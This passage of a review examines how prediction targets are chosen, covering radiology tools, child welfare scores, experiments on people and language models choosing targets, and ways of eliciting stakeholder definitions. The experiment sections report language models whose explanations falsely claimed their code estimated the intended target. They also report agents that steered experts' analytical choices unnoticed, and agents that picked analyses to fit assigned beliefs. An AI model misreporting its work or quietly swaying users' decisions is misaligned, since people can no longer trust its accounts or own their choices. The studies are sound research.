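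For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues oppose making data scientists fix their label before they train a model. They accept that letting them adjust the label as they go has a drawback, which they call *standard erosion*. In several projects, people gradually accepted a less valid label in return for better predictions or a simpler model. Several interviewees had firm limits for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue. They were more flexible about validity, probably because no single number measures it. Guerdan and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for each criterion at the start and stopping if no available label meets them all.

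One interviewee did stop a project. The model predicted coeliac disease test results quite accurately, but only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had taken the test, and the clinic wanted to screen everybody. This mismatch was not visible in the accuracy figure. The data scientist noticed it by asking how patients had got into the data, and later learned of a statistical method that might have saved the project.

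The case for improvisation is convincing, within limits, since the essay example would have been hard to foresee. However, the evidence consists of data scientists' own accounts, and many of the best examples come from very experienced people. Guerdan and colleagues did not interview the doctors, teachers or students affected by the results. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how readily data scientists in general trade validity for accuracy.

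### Five radiology tools in one hospital

Hospitals often buy models whose labels somebody else has chosen. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for eleven months in 2019 while it considered five such tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and did 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were doctors, and most still read scans regularly.

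The table shows the accuracy that developers reported for each tool, where their labels came from, and which labels the hospital used when it tried the tool on its own patients. The figures for brain tumours are Dice coefficients, and the others are AUROCs.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
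| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.90–0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

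The managers began with the AUROC, which radiologists have used for decades to judge new equipment. They took an AUROC close to 1 to mean that a tool would rarely make mistakes in practice, and compared it with that of human experts.

Next, they looked into where the labels came from, mainly to find out how well qualified the labellers were. One manager would have trusted the bone age tool more if she had known that experienced paediatric radiologists, rather than college students, had labelled the images.

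The managers were satisfied with the reported figures, so they piloted the tools, and all five did worse than expected. One manager called an outline from the brain tumour tool "atrocious"; it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

To explain the results, the managers compared how the tools and the doctors worked. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and left out clinical information that doctors considered very important. In the study of the other breast tool, the researchers withheld patients' earlier scans from the radiologists reading the mammograms so that the doctors and the software would have the same information. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier scans would be guilty of malpractice. The developers reported that the tool's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. If that comparison used these readings, it showed only that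 the tool did better than radiologists who lacked the earlier scans they would normally use.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what", the answers that experts record, and "know-how", the practices by which they reach those answers. A radiologist who is unsure may order another kind of scan, look at old images or phone a colleague, but the label contains only the final answer.

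The managers also came to doubt their own labels. Doctors estimate a child's bone age by finding the image in an atlas that most closely matches the child's X-ray. Several atlases exist, and doctors disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. One manager admitted having no idea how good the experts were. When the managers looked at the neuroradiologist's outline of a brain tumour, they found patchy areas in the middle and described very different ways they would have drawn it themselves. The outline followed the department's protocol, but one manager suspected the protocol was not a good standard.

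The two breast tools are a different case, because a biopsy or long-term follow-up can show whether a patient had cancer. The developers' labels for these tools were better than the hospital's, so when a tool disagreed with the hospital's radiologist, the tool may have been right. One manager reported that both the mammogram tool and the radiologists had often been wrong. The managers could not decide what to conclude, and the future of both tools remained unclear. The ultrasound tool also slowed doctors down, because they had to draw two boxes around each suspicious area.

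The other three tools went forward, although the managers still did not know how accurate they were. They thought the existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it, and they hoped the bone age tool would help them develop a better method. The chest tool would only change the order in which doctors read X-rays. One manager did not mind if it moved some healthy patients up the queue, as long as it did not miss urgent ones. The managers wanted this tool to help doctors see urgent patients sooner, and a set of AUROCs for 14 diseases does not measure that. The head of the department had also already approved the tool, so the evaluation may not have decided the matter.

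The pilots can't show how much of the disappointment was due to the labels. The hospital's patients and scanners may have differed from the developers', and the managers had picked these tools partly for their high figures. Tools picked this way tend to do worse in a second test even if their labels are excellent. But the study does show that the doctors discovered the problems by looking at individual scans alongside the tool's answer and the label.

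Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts make the final decision where medical knowledge is very uncertain, and that developers in other areas test tools against something closer to experts' working practice. Such tests would be fairer to the doctors but would not show who was right, because good practice does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and the managers who trusted their own methods had no way to check the results for some of these tasks.

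### What a child welfare score measures

All of the hospital's managers were doctors, so the study contains nothing about what patients wanted to know. In child welfare, researchers have asked some of the families whom the models score.

When someone calls an American child welfare hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers also see a risk score based on hundreds of items of administrative data. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the score reflects how likely the children are to experience "adverse child welfare related outcomes" in the following months. It is meant for calls that leave the worker with incomplete information, and guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high.

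For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had experience of the child welfare system. Fourteen were parents affected by it, and 20 had worked for an agency or trained in child social work, with some overlap. The researchers explained how predictive models work and asked participants about the models' advantages and drawbacks, and about what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve.

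Several participants thought the scores reflected the agency more than the family. The director of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care and had 31 years' experience of the system, said that six past cases meant the agency had failed six times to help: "It's measuring the system." A lawyer thought the models could just as easily be measuring racism or the extent of surveillance. The director also described the problem of decision dependency, doubting that a model could measure the right thing without data on which social worker the family had, what help it received and how much.

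Some participants wanted instead to find out which families needed childcare, housing or money before anything went wrong. Others wanted a record of what parents were doing well to keep their children safe. Two suggested a tool for teachers, doctors and others legally required to report suspected abuse, which would advise them when a family needed a support service rather than a report. Some were also interested in using the data to evaluate agencies, their staff and foster homes rather than families.

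A better target would still leave some objections unresolved. Many participants liked the idea of predicting who needs help, but some pointed out that parents already avoid asking for help because a request can lead to a report. If the same agency offers help and removes children, a model that correctly identifies struggling families could lead the agency to investigate more of them.

Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. These figures don't represent parents in general, because Stapleton and colleagues, who themselves argue against the current models, found participants through their contacts and an organisation for affected parents. They also heard from very few people who had been in foster care and from nobody under 18. The score is supposed to predict children's safety, and children may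 well define risk differently from their parents.

Staff have had little say either. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs, although methods for including them in design have existed for decades. Workers who use algorithms every day stress that they need to be able to explain them to each other and to policymakers. That depends partly on how the developers defined the outcome, because a worker who doesn't know what counts as an "adverse outcome" can hardly explain a high score.

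Later research has asked staff about tools they actually use. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers observed meetings and noted when a tool helped or frustrated people. They then asked about those moments in 20 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and others, so the answers depended less on memory.

### What published evaluations offer an organisation

Most evaluations in the research literature do not address whether a pilot at a hospital or agency is likely to disappoint. Of the 200 papers that Hutchinson and colleagues examined, 195 evaluated a model.

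| Practice | Papers (of 195) |
|---|---|
| Tested on data like the training data | 175 |
| Tested on a different kind of data | 53 |
| Reported whether differences were statistically significant | 31 |
| Reported error bars or another measure of variation | 26 |

Of 25 papers from a medical imaging conference, few broke their results down by group and none analysed fairness. All 25 tested on data like the training data, and only four also tested on a different kind. A hospital that tries a new tool may therefore be the first to learn how it performs outside its original setting. One manager in the radiology study worried about this with the bone age tool, which had only been tested where it was developed.

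Hutchinson and colleagues don't put this down to carelessness. Researchers usually want to know whether one learning method is better than another, and a test on similar data suits that purpose. Somebody deciding whether to use a model needs to know what will happen when it joins a particular set of people, rules and machines. To treat accuracy as an answer to that, they would have to make six assumptions:

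- only the consequences of using the model matter, and not how its developers made it;
- the inputs and labels capture everything relevant about the setting;
- the inputs stop mattering once the model has made its prediction;
- a single number can express the effects on each person, and an average can express the effects on everyone;
- all errors are equally bad;
- the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet in use.

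The third assumption is easy to overlook. A car's vision system may miss a pedestrian on the pavement or one crossing the road, and an evaluator who looks only at predictions and labels can't tell these mistakes apart. More careful evaluations tend to drop one or two assumptions and keep the rest. For example, a test on new kinds of data drops the last assumption but may still count all errors equally.

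Researchers also publish instruments (datasets, metrics and tools) that organisations can use for their own tests. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on large language models. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. All 12 had rejected published instruments because they doubted the instruments' validity or found them too general, and no more than two of them used the same instrument.

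One interviewee had looked at a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for situations that arise at work, which general chatbot tests did not cover. Half of the interviewees were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Even with a sound instrument, interviewees might not know how high a score had to be before it indicated a problem.

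Practical obstacles ruled out some instruments that might have been good enough. Licences barred commercial teams from using certain datasets, contracts prevented them from sending customers' data to outside tools, and some people had no time to search for instruments. Many wrote their own tests instead. These fit the product better, but outsiders may not be able to tell what they measure.

Some interviewees also gave low priority to measuring harms that they did not know how to fix. This saves time, but it means that which harms a company knows about depends partly on which ones it knows how to fix. Someone the system insults would presumably want the company to count the insult even if it had no fix.

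Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define a concept before building a test for it. For example, if a test counts only negative stereotypes but a company also worries about flattering ones, a written definition would reveal the mismatch before anyone ran the test.

They say that their interviews cannot show how common these problems are. They emailed 73 strangers and interviewed only one, and those who declined often mentioned confidentiality. People who had struggled with published instruments were probably more willing to talk. Hutchinson and colleagues' survey does provide counts, but only of what researchers publish. It would have missed CarCorp's project, which ended before there was a working model to evaluate.

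## Experiments on how people and language models choose a target

Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had accepted a less valid label in return for better predictions. Unlike interviews, an experiment can show whether the same people would have chosen differently with other tools, because researchers give everyone the same goal and data and vary only the help they get.

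### Fifty-five possible labels

Training and testing a model takes time, so data scientists usually try only a few labels. Newer software makes each attempt much faster. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how people choose when every possible label comes with a quick score. They recruited 48 university students in science and technology. All had completed a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied machine learning to a real problem.

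The student participants worked with a survey about the effects of covid-19 on college students. Their goal was to find respondents whose mental health had suffered or, in another task, respondents whose academic performance had. No column recorded either outcome directly. A participant could choose one of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the label, or join two with "or", as in "feel worried about mental health or feel angry while attending classes". This gave 55 possible labels (10 single answers and 45 pairs). For each label a participant tried, the software trained a logistic regression model and showed the model's sensitivity.

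Participants had up to 15 minutes to pick the label they thought would work best in practice, considering both its relevance to the goal and the model's sensitivity. Guo and colleagues did not tell them how to weigh the two.

To score relevance, a language model converted the wording of the label and the wording of the goal into two lists of numbers, $v_d$ and $v_c$. The score was the cosine of the angle between them,

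$$\text{relevance} = \frac{v_d \cdot v_c}{\lVert v_d \rVert \, \lVert v_c \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The interface came in four versions. One gave no recommendations, one ranked the 55 labels by relevance, and one ranked them by sensitivity. The fourth used both measures and put the labels on the *Pareto front* at the top. A label is on the Pareto front if no other label beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Each participant did two tasks with different versions, so 24 people used each version.

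The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

| Version of the interface | Compared with | Relevance of chosen label | Sensitivity of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | Ranked by relevance | 1.14 lower | Higher (no effect size reported) |
| No recommendations | Ranked by both | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
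| Ranked by sensitivity | Ranked by relevance | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Ranked by sensitivity | Ranked by both | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |

These are large effects. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 1.16 would mean that a random label from the combined-ranking group was more relevant than one from the group with no recommendations about 79% of the time.

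The group without recommendations is the most interesting because nothing in the interface steered them towards any label. On average, they began by looking at highly relevant labels and gradually moved to less relevant ones that gave higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias*. Their explanation is that people can easily see a number go up but have to think about whether a label fits the goal. Participants with the relevance ranking also moved towards higher sensitivity, but they mostly stayed with labels that scored above 0.45 for relevance, apparently because the displayed score worked as a warning.

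The participants were apparently unaware of the difference. Whichever version they used, they described their final choice as "moderately relevant", and on average they said they gave relevance and sensitivity similar importance.

Guo and colleagues judged relevance with the same score that two of the versions displayed, so people who simply followed the displayed number would seem to have made better choices. To check this, the researchers also calculated relevance scores from judgements that participants had made before each task about which of two labels was more relevant. These scores gave the same pattern.

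The automatic score also agreed with four other students about as well as they agreed with each other. For mental health, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.44 between the score and the students and 0.45 among the students. For academic performance, it was 0.64 and 0.49. But similar wording is a limited kind of relevance. A question about insomnia might reveal a lot about a student's mental health without using similar words, and a psychologist would be more likely to notice that than the students or the software.

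Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might also not be swayed by a high score, because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful. Because the researchers selected the survey answers so that relevance and sensitivity conflicted, the experiment shows what people do in such cases, but not how often they arise.

The experiment doesn't show that speed caused the drift, either. Guo and colleagues suggest that fast feedback encourages people to pursue better performance, but all four versions were fast, so there was no slow one for comparison. The choice of metric may also have contributed. Joining two answers with "or" makes a label more common, and models often find a larger share of common outcomes than of rare ones, so some participants may have been drawn to broader labels rather than more predictable ones.

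### Language models that write prediction code

An analyst can now ask a language model to write the whole program and let it choose what the program will estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, by Zhang and Coston, tests how well language models handle decision dependency, the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. The intended target was always the outcome a person would have without the intervention.

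| Setting | Intervention | Recorded outcome | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Investigation after a hotline call | New referral within six months | Risk of a new referral without an investigation |
| Healthcare | Care management programme | Cost of care | Expected cost without the programme |
| Employment | Job training | Earnings | Expected earnings without training |

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt. Each described the task and the data, included ten example rows, and asked for Python code. One gave no further guidance. Three explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, with increasing detail about the target. Another stated the target and the main assumption in symbols. Another told the model to train only on people who had not received the intervention, and the last combined the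 target, the assumption and this training instruction.

They sent these prompts repeatedly to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six older ones in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model judged whether the code used a valid method for the intended target. On a sample of the newer models' responses, this judge agreed with one of the researchers in 104 of 105 cases. The table shows how often the code used a valid method.

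| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Shortest plain description | Older | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Shortest plain description | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

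The newer models could evidently write the right code, since almost all of them did when given a few plain sentences about the setting. Without those sentences, their results varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 used a valid method in 24 of 30 child welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, though both did so every time in the employment setting. Zhang and Coston suspect that employment was easier because the data came from a job-training study that is famous in research on cause and effect, which the models may have seen discussed in training.

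Calling the other responses failures is slightly harsh, because the prompt without guidance specified the recorded outcome as the thing to predict, and most of the code did predict it. That code would have suited an agency that wanted to forecast its workload. A good human analyst would probably have asked what the predictions were for, but each test consisted of one request and one response, so the model could not have gotten an answer.

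The healthcare result also probably matters less for the predictions than it appears to. Only about 0.9% of the patients in that dataset had joined the programme, so the programme can barely have changed the average recorded cost, although it may matter more for the sickest patients. The experiment did not test whether the models would object to using cost as a label, so even a response counted as correct would have predicted cost instead of need.

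In many responses, the explanation mentioned decision dependency but the code did not account for it. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of their child welfare responses, 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. In one employment response, for example, the code learned from the earnings of everyone, whether or not they had received training. The accompanying text explained that the code "does not estimate earnings without training".

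Some responses discussed decision dependency but gave code that did not solve it. If the response warned of this, an analyst who read it could ask for a different program. All 21 employment responses of this kind contained such a warning, as did 63 of the 86 in child welfare, but only 25 of the 60 in healthcare. The rest discussed the problem without making clear that the code had left it unsolved, so an analyst might reasonably assume that the program dealt with it.

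Some explanations were false. When older models received one of the three plain-language prompts, 8.1% of their responses claimed to estimate the intended target even though the code did not, or even though the explanation misdescribed the code. Without guidance, 3.8% did. The models probably repeated the prompts' extra detail about the target in their explanations even when they didn't change the code. With the same prompts, only 0.15% of the newer models' responses made such claims.

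Correct code can still depend on a false assumption. When prompted to train only on people without the intervention, nearly all the models did so, but only 21% of the newer models' valid responses and 2% of the older models' mentioned any assumption behind the method.

Even when a prompt names the target, agents' conclusions can still depend on how the evidence is presented. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which conclusions depended heavily on whether the presentation fitted prior beliefs. The gap between the two presentations was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 points when the prompt named the target, and to 54 when the prompt also identified the measurements taken after the exposure, which did not belong in the analysis.

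### Analysts whose agent took a side

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code while the expert still decides what to measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full account of the same study, tested this in a randomised trial with 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended whether the cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it.

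The analysis described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was the outcome measure, either crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. The others were how to make the comparison, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service, and whether large farms should count for more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly for that option, and the participants were not told about the coin flip.

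Zhang and Coston report that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, and 92% of the time for the outcome measure alone. If the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be 50%. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them.

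The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and may have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. This exploratory analysis needs repeating, but it suggests that whoever chooses the measure has a large influence on the decision, even without arguing for a particular outcome.

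The participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that a coin flip had influenced the choice of measure.

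Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. The study can't distinguish people who found the argument convincing from people who went along with it to save effort. Herdagdelen and colleagues had also told the agent to favour one side, which may have made it more persuasive than an agent without that instruction. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect of this size is unlikely to depend on that.

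The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An analyst who refused the agent's help might therefore choose the measure herself but calculate it incorrectly.

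In the same report, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. This seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. The two findings are compatible if expertise mainly helps people spot errors. Using yield per hectare is not an error, so checking the code would not have given an expert any reason to reject it.

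### Delegating the choice

Suppose an insurer's analyst asks an agent for a model to choose patients for a care programme, and the data include a cost column. The agent may well use that column as the label and predict the cost recorded under past care. If its explanation presents this choice as sensible, the analyst will probably accept it, and a high score on the test data will give her little reason to look for a label that is closer to need but harder to predict. These experiments give some support to each step, but none of them tested the whole sequence. Zhang and Coston did not measure how analysts reacted to the responses, and Guo and colleagues' participants did not interact with an agent.

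The evidence supports letting language models write the code much more than letting them choose the target. Once a person had explained the setting, the newer models almost always wrote a suitable program. They lacked information about what the predictions were for, which an analyst can supply only after finding it out.

If she leaves the choice to the agent, the result may depend on its instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data and question, partly because they tried different analyses and then selected the ones that supported those beliefs. An agent without such instructions may still have preferences. If many organisations use the same agent, they could all adopt the same measure and mistake this for independent agreement. IT之家 reports that the researchers raised this danger.

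They suggest that the agent ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest case for each option. Turner proposes standing instructions telling the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These ideas are easy to try, but the experiment did not test them. Of the remedies here, only Guo and colleagues' relevance score has experimental support, and it worked on students who had no professional stake in the result.

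All of these tasks were short, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. A data scientist who spends months improving a score has more time to drift from the original goal than a student with 15 minutes. But a longer project also gives other people time to object, as the students did when the essay-marking software almost never gave a six. Analysts might also be more careful because of their professional reputation and the risk of harming somebody, or less careful because of deadlines.

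The experiments also fixed the options in advance. The students had ten survey answers to work with, the language models had one outcome column, and the analysts' agents argued for one of two options. In a real project, people can reject all the available labels and collect new data, or ask those affected what they need. The analysts couldn't ask the farming cooperative's members because the cooperative was fictional. A real farmer could have told them whether land or money was scarcer, which would have been a better basis than a coin flip for choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost.

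## Ways to find out how stakeholders define the target

Most targets are harder to ask about than a farmer's scarcest resource. A researcher who asks a patient, a nurse and a programme manager which patients "need more help" will probably get three different answers, none precise enough for a computer to apply to a medical record. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for drawing out stakeholders' definitions. The main methods differ in who takes part and what they produce.

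| Method | Who usually takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct systematisation | Evaluators and the people they consult | Turn a broad idea into an explicit definition | A written definition and its boundaries |
| Delphi process | A panel, mostly of experts | Vote and comment in several rounds | A list or rule that most of them accept |
| Participatory design | Users and affected people | Discuss examples, compare options or write rules | Criteria, or a model of each person's preferences |
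| Joint prototyping | Data scientists and experts in the field | Try out rough models together | A revised label, or a reason to abandon one |
| Rubric writing | Whoever will judge the outputs | Rate examples and revise their criteria | A set of checks for scoring |

### From a broad idea to an explicit definition

*Construct systematisation* is the step of defining a concept explicitly before measuring it. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-level scheme from political science. The *background concept* is everything people associate with a phrase such as "needs more help". The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, for example "likely to stop managing at home within six months". The *measurement instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, such as a questionnaire and a rule for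 scoring it, and the *measurements* are the numbers. The systematised concept is therefore a written target, and the instrument is its operationalisation.

Separating the levels lets people argue about whether the definition is right before they argue about whether the questionnaire measures it. When staff at CarCorp chose credit scores as a label, for example, they had no agreed definition of a good lead to check the scores against.

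*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a version for organisations deciding whether to adopt an AI system. It comes from FRAME, a research forum on real-world AI evaluation at Virginia State University. Evaluators interview or survey the people who will make the decision, use the system or live with its effects, and read internal documents. They group the answers into named constructs, link each one to things they could observe, and record the result in a "Context Brief".

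The paper's example is a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. One person asks whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, which the evaluators classify as "productivity". Another worries that employees will lose their skills, which they classify as "over-reliance". The brief then lists what the evaluators still need to find out and couldn't learn from an accuracy score, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides.

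The method doesn't come close to producing a label, and "productivity" is vaguer than the question it came from. The example is also hypothetical, so it can't show whether the process works in a real organisation. The paper lists applicants among the affected groups, but the sample brief names only recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders. Context specification is one step in a longer evaluation cycle. *CIRCLE* (2026) describes later steps, where evaluators run trials with large and varied groups of people and score what they observe using rubrics tied to stakeholders' priorities.

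A team can also ask people to critique an existing definition. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) did this with "erasure", a kind of harmful language that includes denying that a social group exists or playing down its suffering. In six workshops, 23 participants gave their own examples and definitions. They then sorted sample sentences into erasure, other harm and no harm, and reviewed a list of twelve patterns from the existing definition. Their views largely matched it, but they also found unclear boundaries and gaps. Asking for their definitions first was sensible, because seeing the list could easily have shaped their answers. The researchers kept the final say and did not build a scoring tool, so the study shows that the definition could change, but not that the resulting labels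 would be better.

Systematisation takes a lot of work, and many teams skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write a useful first draft. One version worked from a single prompt, while the other searched the literature and then simulated a panel of experts discussing the concept over several rounds. Both versions defined hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and the researchers compared the drafts with definitions they had extracted from published papers.

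One expert spent about 15 hours assessing each concept. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 out of 5 for clarity. One draft defined a target group by a list of characteristics, but its options for raters left some of them out and added migration status, which was not in the definition.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the labels under one definition reveal about the labels under another. They annotated the same texts under both, trained a simple model to predict one set of labels from the other, and calculated

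$$\text{recoverability} = 1 - \frac{CE}{H},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the other set and $CE$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A value of 1 would mean that one set of labels fully determines the other. The values were between 0.345 and 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric, and between 0.124 and 0.317 for empathy. Some of the difference comes from format, since one definition of empathy used rating scales and the others used categories. Even so, whoever writes the definition evidently has a large influence on the labels.

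The two experts co-authored the paper, and nobody tested whether raters who used the drafts would produce better labels. Agarwal and colleagues say that a simulated panel is no substitute for real experts or affected communities.

### Agreement by repeated voting

In a *Delphi process*, panel members individually answer a series of questionnaires. Between rounds, the organisers report the results and comments, and members can change their answers. According to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), medical experts often use the technique to agree on good practice when evidence is limited, conflicting or absent.

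Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) used it in *Metrics Reloaded* to choose metrics for medical and biological images. Their consortium of 73 experts held five workshops and completed nine surveys between 2020 and 2022, and produced a decision tree. A user fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of facts about the task, and the answers lead to a set of metrics. For example, someone planning radiotherapy would answer that exact boundaries matter, while someone tracking cells might care more about where the cells' centres are. They could use the same neural network but should score it differently.

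The framework generally recommends using a boundary metric alongside the Dice coefficient. This addresses the problem in the heart study, where errors at the edges hardly changed the coefficient. For most tasks, the framework recommends several complementary metrics.

The panel approved each of the decision tree's ten parts with more than the required 75% agreement, and at most 7% disagreed with any part. But Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists to show quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another, so they relied on the votes, on comments from other researchers, and on applying the framework to example problems. Most of the recommended metrics compare the software's output with a reference annotation. The fingerprint includes a question about how reliable that reference is, but a user who answers every question carefully may still have only a poor reference.

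Clinical researchers use Delphi processes to decide what to measure. A *core outcome set* is a short list of outcomes that every trial of treatments for a particular disease should report. Researchers usually collect possible outcomes from earlier trials and interviews with patients, then ask patients and professionals to rate each one from 1 to 9. One common rule keeps an outcome if at least 70% of people rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. Doubtful cases are settled at a meeting, and researchers choose how to measure each outcome in a separate step.

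Patients can change which outcomes a core set includes. The core set that professionals agreed on for rheumatoid arthritis in the early 1990s did not include fatigue. At a 2002 conference of OMERACT, the group behind that set, patients described fatigue as a major concern, and OMERACT later recommended that trials measure it. A developer could look for candidate labels in such a set, although outcomes chosen for comparing treatments won't always suit a decision about whom to treat.

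How much a minority can affect a Delphi process depends on the voting rule. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, used a Delphi process to write recommendations for documenting and using datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer et al., 2024) reports that, on average, members of the public made up 15.6% of participants in the project's three online surveys, and computer and data scientists made up 30.5%. The surveys dropped an item only if at least 75% voted to exclude it. If every member of the public had opposed an item and everyone else had supported it, the item would have had about 84% support and would not have been dropped.

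No item reached the threshold for exclusion in the surveys, but 26 people then discussed each item at a two-day meeting, removed three and added one. Participation also fell from 194 people in the first survey to 106 in the second. If people who disagree are more likely to drop out, agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind.

An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing each group's votes, or by requiring a majority within every group. Alderman and colleagues plotted each item's results by stakeholder type, which would reveal an item that the public disliked even if the combined results looked like consensus.

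### Criteria from the people affected

*Participatory design* involves users and affected people in making the system. In WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and some wrote explicit rules. The researchers built a model of each person's preferences. For each new donation, all the models ranked the possible recipients, and an algorithm combined the rankings.

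The label here is a person's stated choice, so the system doesn't treat the charity's past decisions as correct. In a simulation using past donations, the combined algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the charity had, without longer journeys. That is better only for someone who wants food to go to poorer areas. The researchers also had to settle how many votes each group should have, so they asked the participants, who gave the charity's staff the largest share.

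Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, carried out every step from talking with stakeholders to scoring images. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from the Indian state of Kerala. Participants looked at photographs and AI-generated pictures of objects from their own culture, or heard descriptions of them. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why, then listed the most important features of a good picture.

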